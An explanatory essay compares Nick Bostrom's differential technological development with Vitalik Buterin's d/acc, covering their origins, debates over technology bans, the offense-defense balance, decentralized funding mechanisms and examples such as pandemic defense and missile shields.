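# Vitalik Buterin's d/acc and Nick Bostrom's differential technological development

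## Bostrom's proposal and the ideas before it

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, proposed differential technological development (DTD) in 2002. DTD means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that defenses arrive before the threats they protect against. Vitalik Buterin, a programmer and co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed d/acc in 2023. He also favors protective technologies but wants them not to concentrate power. The online essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* describes d/acc as a variation on DTD that puts more weight on speeding up defense than on slowing down offense.

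### The argument of 2002

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom surveyed the ways humanity's future could permanently end. He defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential, and he thought it misguided to put the total probability of such a disaster below 25 percent. Most of the serious risks on his list come from technology, and several come from technology that nobody has built yet. People learned to cope with epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by trial and error, but that method fails for existential risks because no one would be able to learn from the first error. Permanently halting technological development would also be an existential disaster by Bostrom's definition, because civilization would lose its potential.

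Bostrom's argument about how to choose among technologies starts from the weakness of bans. He wrote that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent its development. The world has many independent powers and fairly limited surveillance, so some developers will evade a ban, at least where the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. Regulation that some producers evade may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with a machine that copies itself in the natural environment, a single breach could be terminal. Governments and funders therefore cannot count on preventing such a machine forever, but they can influence how fast various technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive.

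Bostrom defined differential technological development (DTD) as trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to hasten beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, he wanted vaccines and sensors sooner and biological weapons later. He also wanted to hasten surveillance and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. He regarded developments that help attackers and defenders equally as neutral for security, except when countries "we identify as responsible" make them. Those developments are an advantage because they widen the lead over potential enemies. His definition sets no condition on who ends up holding the technology, and this exception leans toward letting a few trusted states hold more of it.

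Bostrom reworded the principle in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He replaced "implementation" with "development", which is probably a smaller change than it looks, since in 2002 he already wanted to delay the development of biological weapons as well as their spread. He also singled out technologies that "raise the level of existential risk" as the ones to slow, and added natural dangers to those that protective technologies should reduce. Finally, he extended the principle to disasters short of extinction, on the scale of 15 percent of the world's people dying or world output falling by half.

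### The nanotechnology example

Bostrom worked out the 2002 argument most fully for molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects to atomic precision. In his scenario, a leading laboratory has just made an assembler, a device that can build a large range of structures from a design, feedstock and energy. A malicious person could use it to make bacteria-sized robots that feed on organic matter and copy themselves, and these could eat up the biosphere. The defense would be a global immune system of protective nanomachines. Bostrom judged the robots considerably easier to develop than the immune system, so he expected a period of vulnerability before the defense was ready. Regulators would have little to track in that period, because nanotechnology might not need the rare isotopes or large, easily identified plants that nuclear weapons require.

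This is a claim about the offense-defense balance, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. As the balance moves toward defense, harms become less likely and less severe. Bostrom expected nanotechnology to favor attackers at first, and he considered it desirable for defenses to be in place before many independent powers had the offensive capability. Some powers could still hold the weapon, but their number matters because a technology that many already share is extremely hard to contain.

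Bostrom did not expect research on defenses alone to produce that order. Elsewhere in the paper he imagined that designs for the destructive robots were already on the internet and that other laboratories would soon have assemblers. In that case, he argued, states should temporarily limit the uses of assemblers, monitor compliance and press reluctant countries to join. If persuasion failed, they should use force or the threat of it, and he accepted a preemptive strike on a sovereign nation as a last resort. The restrictions would last until reliable countermeasures were in place. Even a successful defense against terrorists would leave the danger of an arms race between states with nanotechnology, each with strong incentives to build up its arsenal and, in a crisis, to strike first.

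### If everything gets invented anyway

Critics often object that steering research is futile because someone will develop any feasible technology anyway. Bostrom accepted a version of this premise, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* traces it to a chapter he published in 2009. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in the introductory essay *Differential technological development*, he says roughly that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops.

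In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg points out that the conjecture cannot be true of every possible machine, because the number of designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, while the resources within reach are finite. He takes the conjecture to be about significant capabilities, and the historical record gives that reading some support. For example, Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991.

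A gap of 170 years also shows how much the conjecture leaves open about when a technology will arrive, and DTD tries to change that timing. In the passages that *Differential technological development* reproduces, Bostrom argued that it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, and that funding can affect all of these. He also noticed that scientists call it futile to cut funding for a risky field because researchers abroad would do the work anyway, but almost never call it futile to increase funding, although the same argument would apply. One explanation is self-interest. Another is that a country that funds a harmful technology gets a small benefit while the whole world shares the larger harm, so even a fairly altruistic government may take the benefit if it believes the harm will come regardless.

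*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that protective technology should ideally arrive before the dangerous technology it counters. Where that is impossible, a shorter gap between the two leaves less time in which other countermeasures, or luck, have to hold. Delaying a dangerous invention also helps if civilization is gradually getting better at handling such inventions. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and suggests that if they had come first, the New World might have escaped its massive pandemics.

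DTD requires foresight. The 2019 paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball stands for a technology that by default devastates the civilization that draws it. Bostrom conceded that DTD makes little sense if the color of each ball is a complete surprise. Researchers need some clue in advance, such as a texture that tends to go with a color. He also conceded that no order of development solves the problem where attackers keep the advantage even once technology is mature. For those cases he looked to policing and global governance.

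One might also doubt that anyone needs to slow anything. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contains a small model in which faster science improves safety without any sorting of technologies. Let large organizations have capabilities A, which grow at a rate g per year, and let small organizations get the same capabilities T years later, so that they have A/(1 + g)^T. If a share s of what the large organizations have is protective and a share o of what the small ones have is offensive, then

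protective capabilities / offensive capabilities = (s/o) × (1 + g)^T.

The ratio rises with g however small s is compared with o. With a lag of 20 years, for example, growth of 2 percent multiplies s/o by 1.49 and growth of 3 percent multiplies it by 1.81. A slowdown lets small groups catch up. The model also allows for AI giving small organizations a fraction x of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for. The ratio still rises with g as long as x is below 1, but the effect is smaller. With x at one half, the same two growth rates multiply s/o by 1.20 and 1.29. When x reaches 1, the ratio no longer depends on g.

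The result is a useful warning against assuming that a general slowdown is safe, but it is weaker as an objection to DTD. The model gives offensive capabilities to small organizations, which leaves out the arms race between states that worried Bostrom. A better ratio of defense to offense helps little if a single successful attack is fatal. The model also treats s and o as fixed, whereas DTD aims to change them.

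### Whether imperfect bans help

The claim about bans has drawn the most direct criticism of any step in the 2002 argument. Michael Nielsen finds it overly dismissive in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). He writes that locks on a house are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar. His main example is nuclear power. Public opposition did not stop it overall, but plausibly stopped or considerably delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology that had large commercial potential. It did so mostly without a legislative ban, by raising costs until developers left much of the field unexplored. Nielsen concludes that commercial potential is far from intrinsic to a technology, since public sentiment can change it. He leaves open whether the outcome for nuclear power was good for humanity.

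The example weakens the premise that profitable technologies are practically unstoppable. The comparison with locks is less apt, because a burglar who gets past one lock robs one house, while a self-copying robot that gets past one ban may destroy everything. That is why Bostrom separated the ozone chemicals from the robots. An imperfect ban on the robots would only delay them, but DTD depends on delay, and Bostrom's own plan for assemblers was a temporary restriction backed by force, so he and Nielsen differ less than Nielsen's criticism suggests.

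By 2019 they differed even less. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* rejects a general halt to research but accepts that it can make sense to forgo "particularly perilous directions of advancement". Bostrom's example is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that could make it possible to produce weapons material with less energy or a smaller plant. He could not see how slightly cheaper nuclear power would compensate for that risk.

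Sandberg's chapter has the broadest evidence on whether technology bans work. US export controls on encryption largely failed in the 1990s because code is easy to move. Decades of drug prohibition have left production and use widespread while drastically reducing scientific research on the drugs. By contrast, a 1995 United Nations protocol prohibited blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, and interest in them appears low. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning, which few people wanted anyway. None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective, but he concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong and when many parties have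 a say.

That supports Bostrom on the point most important to his argument, because the technologies he feared were the cheap, hidden kind. It supports Nielsen on most of the rest. Sandberg adds a reason to put more effort into the half of DTD that speeds up protective technologies. A protective technology needs only one willing funder, while stopping a technology that any one group could release requires every group to abstain. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that one will misjudge the danger and go ahead.

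### Earlier ideas: influence and resemblance

Bostrom's 2002 paper draws on two earlier writers. One is Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularized nanotechnology in the 1980s with his book *Engines of Creation*. Bostrom cites the book for the "active shield", the defensive system in his main example, for the difficulty of regulating nanotechnology, and for the view that malicious use is a bigger worry than accidents. Drexler had thus already worked out much of the detail of the problem DTD was meant to solve, a weapon that is easier to build than the shield against it.

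Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine in 2000 that humanity should give up research into the most dangerous technologies, including nanotechnology. His influence on Bostrom is harder to measure. Bostrom thanks Joy for discussions, but his only comment on the article, in an endnote, is that the controversy around it drew attention to some of the same risks. Bostrom's case against relying on bans reads like a reply to Joy, though it does not name him. EA Forum's *Differential progress* describes DTD as originally an alternative to slowing technological progress as a whole, which is broader than what Joy proposed.

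Other precedents only resemble DTD. The oldest is Mohism, the school of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States era. According to Sandberg, the Mohists tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states, and they developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and aided cities under attack to make aggressive war impractical. He suggests this may be the earliest attempt to speed up some technologies to reduce the harm done by others. The parallel is good, but Bostrom's paper does not mention the Mohists, and Sandberg does not claim that they influenced it.

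The political scientist Robert Jervis is also absent from its 104 references. In his 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", Jervis asked when one state's efforts to protect itself frighten its neighbors into arming. He argued that states have reason to arm quickly and strike early if attacking is easier than defending, but that each can be secure without threatening the rest if defending is easier. It also matters whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, because if they can, a country can show others that it has armed only for defense. Bostrom's worry about nanotechnic states that strike first has the same logic, but for it he cites a 2000 conference paper on nanotechnology and security by Mark Gubrud.

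The term "offense-defense balance" is now used well beyond the study of war between states, and its meaning has become looser. According to *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it was originally used to assess the likelihood of conflict and the strategic balance between opposing forces. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), it means how much each side must invest to win, relative to the other. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other senses, including the extent of damage and the difficulty of an operation. It concludes that asking which side the balance favors is probably not very useful, since the goal either way is to push it further toward defense. That goal is close to DTD, whereas Jervis mainly asked how states behave under a given balance.

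### How later authors developed it

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord briefly mentioned DTD in *The Precipice* (2020), where he argued that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. He acknowledged that preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, but thought that speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones might still reduce existential risk. In *How can we save the world?* (2021), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about one in six, compared with about one in 10,000 per century from natural causes. If those guesses are anywhere near right, protective technologies are needed mostly to counter other technologies.

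The fullest treatment is *Differential technology development* (2022), by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, including Sandberg. It starts from climate policy, where governments had already advanced low-emission technologies to limit the harm from existing ones. The paper recasts DTD as changing the relative timing of technologies to make use of their interactions. In a post announcing the preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues divided the technologies that reduce risk into three kinds. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a power plant. Defensive technologies leave it unchanged and lower the risk from outside. Substitutes deliver the same benefit with less danger, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuels. Bostrom's 2002 examples were nearly all defensive, so this division widens the range of technologies a funder might look for.

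The group also stated that the approach depends on people being able to anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing, and found that both are sometimes possible. Solar power is the best evidence on timing. Sandberg reports that it received years of deliberate support while it was still uncompetitive, and that the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total volume shipped. The evidence on anticipation is more mixed. In the 1960s Soviet censors saw no reason to withhold Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and American engineers used the published book in developing the stealth bomber.

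*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version, replaced Bostrom's term with "risk-sensitive innovation". Others still use the older name alongside Buterin's. In *Preparing for Launch*, the policy institute IFP lists both differential technology development and defensive accelerationism among the ideas it uses to try to work out the right sequence of technologies for AI.

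## Buterin's d/acc: what it takes from Bostrom and what it adds

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023) during a public dispute over how fast AI should develop. A month earlier, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had released a "techno-optimist manifesto", which presented technology and markets as the way to a much better future. Fortune (2023) called Buterin's essay a response to the manifesto. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) had also been gaining followers for months. Its supporters want technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible with few restraints. Ten days before the essay appeared, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and employees then threatened to quit en masse in his support.

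In a 2024 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Buterin named the OpenAI dispute as one of the triggers for the essay. He wanted to make sure that his beliefs about cryptocurrency and AI safety did not rest on incompatible assumptions. He also saw "far too many plans to save the world" that give a small group great power in the hope that it will use that power wisely, and the dispute gave him an example of what he disliked about them. In his account, a small, unaccountable board had acted on secret information and at first refused to explain itself.

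The essay's main claim is that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that maximizing profit will not automatically produce the right direction. Buterin's evidence is mostly environmental. Air pollution in London has fallen enormously since the Great Smog of 1952 because people worked to reduce it, and the ozone layer is recovering because people acted through an international treaty. Solar panels improved because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to pay for the research. He writes that version N of a civilization's technology often causes a problem that version N+1 fixes, but only if people make the effort.

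These cases are good evidence that progress needs steering, but weaker evidence for differential technological development, because in each the harm came before the remedy. In an online discussion, one reader asked what happens if the problem with version N of a technology is already big enough to wipe out humanity. Bostrom started from that difficulty in 2002, when he argued that trial and error fails for existential risks. Buterin accepts this argument for AI, which he treats as an exception because a superintelligence that turned against people might leave no survivors.

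He also puts far more weight than Bostrom on the harm done by delay. He reproduces a chart of life expectancy in which the dips from both world wars are small next to the rise over the century. He is uneasy about slowing even one sector, because sectors depend on one another. *d/acc* (2025), his follow-up a year later, concedes that the first essay offered no specific strategy for slowing dangerous technologies, only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. So he accepted both halves of DTD in principle, but at first he developed only the half that speeds technologies up.

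### What Buterin credits

Buterin acknowledges in the body of the essay that the idea of promoting technologies that favor defense and discouraging those that favor offense has its roots in effective altruist literature, where it is called "differential technology development". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.) He recommends a 2022 paper explaining the idea, by the Oxford researchers Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, and reproduces a diagram from it.

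Buterin does not name Bostrom in the essay. He credits the effective altruist movement with the idea, which Bostrom named and defined in 2002. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, one effective altruist writer says that Bostrom introduced the concept and that others generalized it under names such as "differential progress".

Near the end of *My techno-optimism*, in a section titled "Is d/acc compatible with your existing philosophy?", Buterin addresses eight audiences. He tells effective altruists that d/acc is "a re-branding" of their own idea, DTD, with "a greater emphasis on liberal and democratic values". This claim calls for some caution because the list is meant to win people over. He also tells e/acc supporters that d/acc is a subspecies of e/acc, and he tells libertarians and solarpunks (people who imagine a green, cooperative high-tech future) much the same about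 their own views. But he uses the word "re-branding" only for DTD, which is a stronger admission than the others.

The influences Buterin named in 2025 relate almost entirely to what d/acc adds to Bostrom's idea. He took the theme of empowerment from the Pirate Parties, which campaigned in Europe in the late 2000s. He placed d/acc in a classical liberal tradition that includes John Stuart Mill, the 19th-century philosopher who valued education alongside liberty, and Stewart Brand, the American writer who promoted "access to tools". He tentatively added the designer Buckminster Fuller, who wanted the whole world to take part in solving its problems. He did not name any of them as a source for the idea of developing technologies in a safer order. Buterin also described d/acc as an extension of the values of the cryptocurrency world, especially decentralization and resistance to censorship,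 and these values are probably its most direct influence.

A later commentary, the chapter *d/acc* in the online series *Technological Metamodernism*, divides the credit in the same way. It attributes the "differential/defensive" part to DTD and treats the "decentralized/democratic" part as Buterin's innovation. The chapter's example is encryption. A government that wants to stop criminals from hiding could demand keys to every encrypted channel, and that could count as DTD. Under d/acc, everyone would get strong encryption, including criminals, in the hope that the protection does more good than harm.

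That division is right about the technologies but slightly unfair to Bostrom's politics. In his 2002 paper, he also recommended peace, international cooperation and "traditions that help democracies prosper", but he listed them as good developments outside technology. Buterin, unlike Bostrom, makes them a test that a protective technology has to pass.

### Why defense should help democracy

Buterin joins the two parts because he argues that history shows a link between them. Where defense is easy, he says, fewer people die, less wealth is destroyed, and open, freedom-respecting government has a better chance. His main example is Switzerland, which leaves great power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He credits its survival partly to excellent political strategy and partly to its mountains. Mountains also protected the stateless societies of Zomia, the highlands of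 Southeast Asia that the anthropologist James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. Buterin contrasts these places with the open Eurasian steppes. He takes a similar contrast from the historian Sarah Paine, between maritime powers, which water protects, and continental ones. He thinks the best situation is one in which voluntary trade is easy and invasion is difficult.

Buterin gives two mechanisms, one concerning threats from outside and the other concerning coercion at home. If attacking is easy, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest or by someone who poses as a protector and never leaves. At home, a more secure internet reduces the need to violate people's privacy to catch hackers, and faster vaccines reduce the need to go after people who spread a disease. Jervis had argued that easy defense lets neighboring states fear each other less,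 and Buterin extends this argument to how states treat their own people.

The historical evidence for this is suggestive at best, because Buterin cites only a few cases and chose them to illustrate the point. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he named the British Empire as an example of a sea power more inclined to value freedom and trade, but Britain also conquered much of the world from its secure home island. Japan is an island country too, and military rulers governed it for centuries.

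Buterin himself supplies the most damaging counterexample to the idea that defense favors freedom. In 2025 he wrote that he wanted defense as in Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". A castle helped a lord hold out against a king, but it also helped him control the peasants outside. Unlike the Alps, which shelter everyone who lives behind them, a castle shelters whoever controls it. Defense therefore helps freedom only if ordinary people share in it, so d/acc has to require decentralization separately from defense.

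One can see that condition at work in the technologies he recommends. He sorts them into four groups. In the physical world there is large-scale defense, including infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, and small-scale defense against disease. In the digital world there is cyber defense, where everyone can agree who the attacker is, and "info defense", where they cannot, as with misinformation. A government could fight misinformation by deciding what is true. Buterin prefers Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write corrections to posts and other users rate them. As he explained to 80,000 Hours, an algorithm assigns two numbers to each note and two to each user. In simplified form it looks for the values that best fit

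rating = friendliness of user + helpfulness of note + (polarity of user × polarity of note).

A note scores high on helpfulness when people who usually disagree with each other like it. If only one political camp likes it, the last term accounts for its good ratings and its helpfulness score stays low. Buterin looked through the top-scoring notes and found that the method worked about as intended. One corrected the novelist Stephen King's claim that Covid was killing over 1,000 people a day, when the figure was for a month. Buterin also admitted that some notes during the war in Gaza appeared a day late, after most readers had formed an opinion, and that users suspected groups of Russian accounts of getting notes about Ukraine taken down.

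### The Gitcoin experiment

Buterin's preference for building protective things over suppressing harmful ones comes partly from an experiment in his own community. Gitcoin Grants funds Ethereum-related projects through quadratic funding, which tops up small donations from a shared pool according to how many people give. In the basic formula, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred people giving $1 each produce (100 × √1)² = $10,000, while one person giving $100 produces (√100)² = $100. Organizers then scale the totals down to fit the pool.

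In the fourth round, some of the highest earners were Twitter influencers whom part of the community considered harmful. Buterin concluded that the system let people signal that something was a public good but not that it was a public bad. He wrote that, taken to the extreme, it would fund both sides of a war. For the fifth round he proposed negative contributions, which would let a person pay $1 to reduce what a project received, but he wrote that "lots of people hated it."

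Buterin concluded from this that crowds handle punishment much worse than reward. Mob justice is the usual example of decentralized government going wrong, so even very democratic organizations tend to leave punishment to a central board. Someone who distrusts central boards therefore has a reason to look for problems that people can solve by building something, such as a better spam filter or a faster vaccine.

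This gives the accelerating half of DTD a new justification. Bostrom favored it because bans don't stop everyone, and Sandberg because a protective technology needs only one willing funder. Buterin adds that bans need an authority to impose them, and that the authority may be dangerous. But Gitcoin's one unpopular voting rule gives this argument little support. It shows how badly a crowd can react to punishing by vote, and governments have other ways to restrict things. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Nielsen largely agrees that people abhor those who take things away, and offers investors who bet against companies as another example, though he notes that such investors were the heroes of *The Big Short*. He adds that people have been quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones, and lists asbestos and DDT among his examples. The ozone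 treaty that Buterin praises also restricted chemicals.

### Dropping one part at a time

In the 2025 essay *d/acc*, Buterin defends the combination by asking what happens if one gives up each part in turn.

Without "defensive", d/acc would be a decentralized version of e/acc. Some people who call themselves d/acc describe their focus as "OFFENSE". Buterin argues that spreading power widely may prevent a dictatorship by one group, but where attacking is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe or of a self-appointed protector taking over permanently. Spreading power also doesn't help if AIs as a whole come to disempower humans as a whole.

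Buterin warns that if defense is not also "decentralized and democratic", the center can itself be the source of the risk. His extreme example is universal surveillance, which he quotes from Bostrom's 2019 paper without naming him, and a milder one is the closed and secretive habits of food and vaccine companies. His main evidence is Covid. He writes that research funded by several major governments may have caused the pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The claim about the pandemic's origin is disputed, so the WHO's delay is better evidence. It shows that a central body can be wrong about defense and leave everyone who relies on it less safe.

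Without "acceleration", d/acc would be an attempt to slow technology or shrink the economy. Buterin objects that growth has been enormously good for people, and that a general slowdown is unstable because whoever cheats gets ahead. He grants that slowing down can work to some extent, citing the success so far of nuclear non-proliferation, but says such strategies "cannot work forever".

That last argument does not apply to DTD, which requires only that particular dangerous technologies be delayed until defenses are ready, and a few decades may be enough for that. The argument about the center does apply to Bostrom, since his definition allows a few powerful states to run the whole program.

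### "Responsible" countries and "good guys"

Bostrom and Buterin come closest to disagreeing directly about whom to trust with power. Bostrom welcomed advances by "responsible" countries even when the advances favored neither attack nor defense. Buterin considered a similar position in 2023, when he discussed e/acc enthusiasm for military technology. He easily saw the good in American weapons sent straight to defend Ukraine. But he wrote that enthusiasm for military technology in general requires believing that the dominant power will "reliably be one of the good guys", now and in the future.

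A few months later he gave 80,000 Hours the example of a person who starts working on military technology because of Ukraine and finds a year later that "something completely different is happening in Gaza". He also said that people might accept the idea of their own government ruling the world, but that they should imagine a dice roll picking the ruler from among the major governments, such as the United States, Russia and China. By 2025 he had made this a principle and extended it to AI, arguing that technology should keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

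This disagreement is partly about experience. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said he was inclined to trust authorities and attributed this to growing up in Australia, where they were mostly benevolent. Buterin answered that he came from "Mother Russia". They also disagree partly about time, and here Buterin has the better case. A judgment that a country is responsible applies to its present government, but every later government inherits the country's weapons and lead.

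Bostrom was less trusting than the single remark suggests. The same 2002 paper recommends gradually moving from national security through unilateral strength to an international system that can prevent arms races. This would address the worry about relying on one country, but Buterin would still want to know who controls the international system.

Nielsen thinks both proposals overlook a different concentration of power. In his notes on DTD, he argues that even "neutral" advances move power within a society toward people who understand technology. He doubts that open-source software, which anyone may inspect and change, solves this for d/acc. He can in principle rewrite his browser, but in practice he is stuck with what its makers give him, and most people are in a weaker position.

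### How readers judged it, and who would pay

The essay won praise from people who wanted to speed up AI and from people who feared it. Wiblin thought it might be the only text recommended by both Andreessen and a popular Twitter account that warned of extinction from AI. Buterin said this was because he had taken two fears seriously, that AI might kill everyone and that efforts to prevent this might create a world dictatorship. Wiblin also raised the more cynical possibility that the essay pleased everyone because it took no side on whether to slow AI down.

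Readers in one online discussion disagreed over what Buterin had achieved. One pointed to a diagram in a 2013 paper by Bostrom and assumed that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had covered the ground about 15 years earlier. This reader still admired the essay because it calmed the conflict with e/acc better than either man had, and thought it helped that accelerationists respected Buterin. In this reader's view, the novelty lay largely in the messenger and the audience, which fits Buterin's word "re-branding" but leaves out his condition about power. Another reader asked for a one-paragraph summary of d/acc and wondered how people could unite behind something so long. A third replied that it did not unite everyone, since it left out those who think dangerous technologies must also slow down.

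Nielsen was more favorable, calling the essay "a thoughtful articulation of what it means to take differential technology development seriously". He liked that it managed tensions between values instead of pursuing one value at any cost. In January 2024 he described his own version of the task, which is close to d/acc, as getting a liberal society to give DTD strong priority while preserving liberal values. He thought d/acc very sensible if no technology is both ruinous and easy to make, but only a good start if such a technology exists.

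Nielsen's most practical objection was about money. He asked how exactly the market should change if profit does not lead to the right technologies. Safety is often a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they pay, so companies supply too little of it. The makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that funding was one of the two main objections he had heard. By then there was some private interest, and Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, had opened a program for defensive technology inspired by Buterin's essay, with an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

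Buterin's condition about power makes this problem harder. He conceded in *d/acc* that removing central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models", because a company often makes its money by being such a point. The decentralization he wants also takes constant work. In Ethereum, the share of the network running on one program, Prysm, fell from above 70 percent to under 45 percent, which he attributed to deliberate, coordinated effort. The *Technological Metamodernism* chapter asks how the wider world could decentralize when doing so is this difficult even in a community already committed to it.

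Buterin's answer in 2025 was to improve public funding mechanisms. He accepted that quadratic funding had turned into a popularity contest that neglected important software few people see. His newest proposal, deep funding, asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third and by how much. Each juror answers only a small random sample. Competing AI models fill in the remaining comparisons, and the mechanism uses the weighted mix of models that best matches the jurors' answers. This might divide a budget more sensibly, but someone still has to provide the money. Buterin himself said that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, were still proprietary.

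## Pandemic defense, missile shields and brain interfaces: what counts as defensive

Both proposals need a way to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Bostrom and Buterin agree most closely about disease. Bostrom's 2002 list of biological defenses included vaccines, sensors, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics. In *d/acc*, Buterin imagined a pandemic in 2042, in a world that had built most of these defenses.

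### A pandemic in 2042

In Buterin's story, wastewater monitoring and open analysis of social media have already stopped two potential pandemics, but a third virus gets further. A day after scientists identify its genetic sequence, people can download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it from a single breath or after 15 minutes in a room. Open-source instructions for making a vaccine with equipment found in any modern medical facility should follow within weeks. Most people do nothing at first, because filters and ventilation already clean the air indoors. About 60 percent of people put on a mask if the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. Two months later the disease has disappeared. Simulations suggested that it might have been five times worse than Covid in an earlier world.

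Bostrom's list covers most of this, since the testers are sensors and diagnostics and the masks are protective gear. Buterin adds air filtering. The larger difference is who runs the system. Bostrom's list doesn't specify whether a ministry or a household should own the sensors. In Buterin's version, thousands of people contribute air readings, and cryptography leaves little risk that anyone will use the data for another purpose. He told 80,000 Hours that open monitoring would also keep a government from hiding an outbreak in its own country.

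Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many people each case infects on average. Below 1, it shrinks. Buterin gives no figures for his virus apart from the 60 percent, so the other numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose each case would infect 3 people, and filtering halves that to 1.5. Suppose also that the 60 percent who follow the protocol each cut their own transmission by 60 percent. Then each case infects

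1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 1.5 × 0.64 = 0.96 people.

Neither measure would be enough alone, since each case would still infect an average of 1.5 people with only filtering and 1.92 with only the protocol. If only half the population took part, the average would be 1.05 and the outbreak would grow. Even at 0.96, an outbreak with 1,000 new cases in one round of infection would still have about 665 ten rounds later, so ending a pandemic in two months would require a lower average.

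Buterin gave 80,000 Hours a much harder case, a plague that kills 45 percent of those infected and spreads from each case to 18 others. He thought filters might remove a typical virus particle from a room in a minute instead of an hour, and that this could plausibly bring the 18 down to nine or less. The protocol of 2042 would fail at nine, because even if 60 percent of people never infected anyone, each case would infect 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 others on average. Vaccines would have to stop the remaining spread, and Buterin wants manufacturers to be able to go from a virus's sequence to a finished vaccine within a few days. He favors nasal vaccines because they may block transmission better and need no specialist to give them.

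Unlike vaccines and most sensors, filtering works on airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet. Buterin pointed out that wastewater detectors tuned to Covid would catch a modified Covid far more easily than a new plague. He also thought many neglected measures of this kind would require no coercion and at most $5 billion in government money.

### Five disputed technologies

An air filter seems to threaten no one. Other technologies are harder to classify, and in his notes on DTD Nielsen lists five that people could call either offensive or defensive. He has often met well-informed people who think a given technology is obviously one or the other, but who disagree about which.

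Nielsen's first example is a second-strike nuclear force, which can retaliate after a nuclear attack. It can devastate another country, but its purpose is to deter anyone from using nuclear weapons. He thinks whether it counts as defensive may depend on the owner's institutions and military doctrine, and on how easily the owner could use the same weapons to strike first, so identical missiles could pose quite different risks in different countries.

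A missile shield only destroys incoming missiles, but its effect depends on what other weapons its owner has. Many analysts argued that Ronald Reagan's proposed "Star Wars" missile shield would upset the balance of mutual deterrence. If the United States had less to fear from Soviet retaliation, it would be more able to launch a first strike, and the Soviet Union might do something rash in response. Jervis had hoped that recognizably defensive weapons would let a country show that it meant no harm, but a shield does not show this when its owner also has a large nuclear arsenal.

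Brain-computer interfaces, which connect a person's brain directly to a machine, are protective in some people's view because they might help humans keep up with far more intelligent AIs. Nielsen notes that they could also let companies or governments influence or even dominate individuals. Buterin agrees about the danger, since the devices could read from and write to people's minds. He wants a security-focused open-source movement to take a leading role in developing them, and asked 80,000 Hours whether people would want Microsoft and Google, or Huawei, to upload their minds. Unlike Bostrom's definition, Buterin's condition about power gives a funder a reason to support one interface and refuse another that works equally well.

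Vaccines are the weakest of the five examples. In his November 2023 notes on Buterin's essay, Nielsen said that withholding a vaccine from an enemy obviously does not make the vaccine offensive. By January 2024 he thought that withholding one could effectively make it offensive. He mentioned accounts of invaders who deliberately spread smallpox among native populations while relying on their own immunity, and imagined similar strategies in future biological warfare. He still considered vaccines clearly protective on balance. The open-source vaccines in Buterin's story would reduce this danger, because a country cannot easily withhold a vaccine that its enemy knows how to make.

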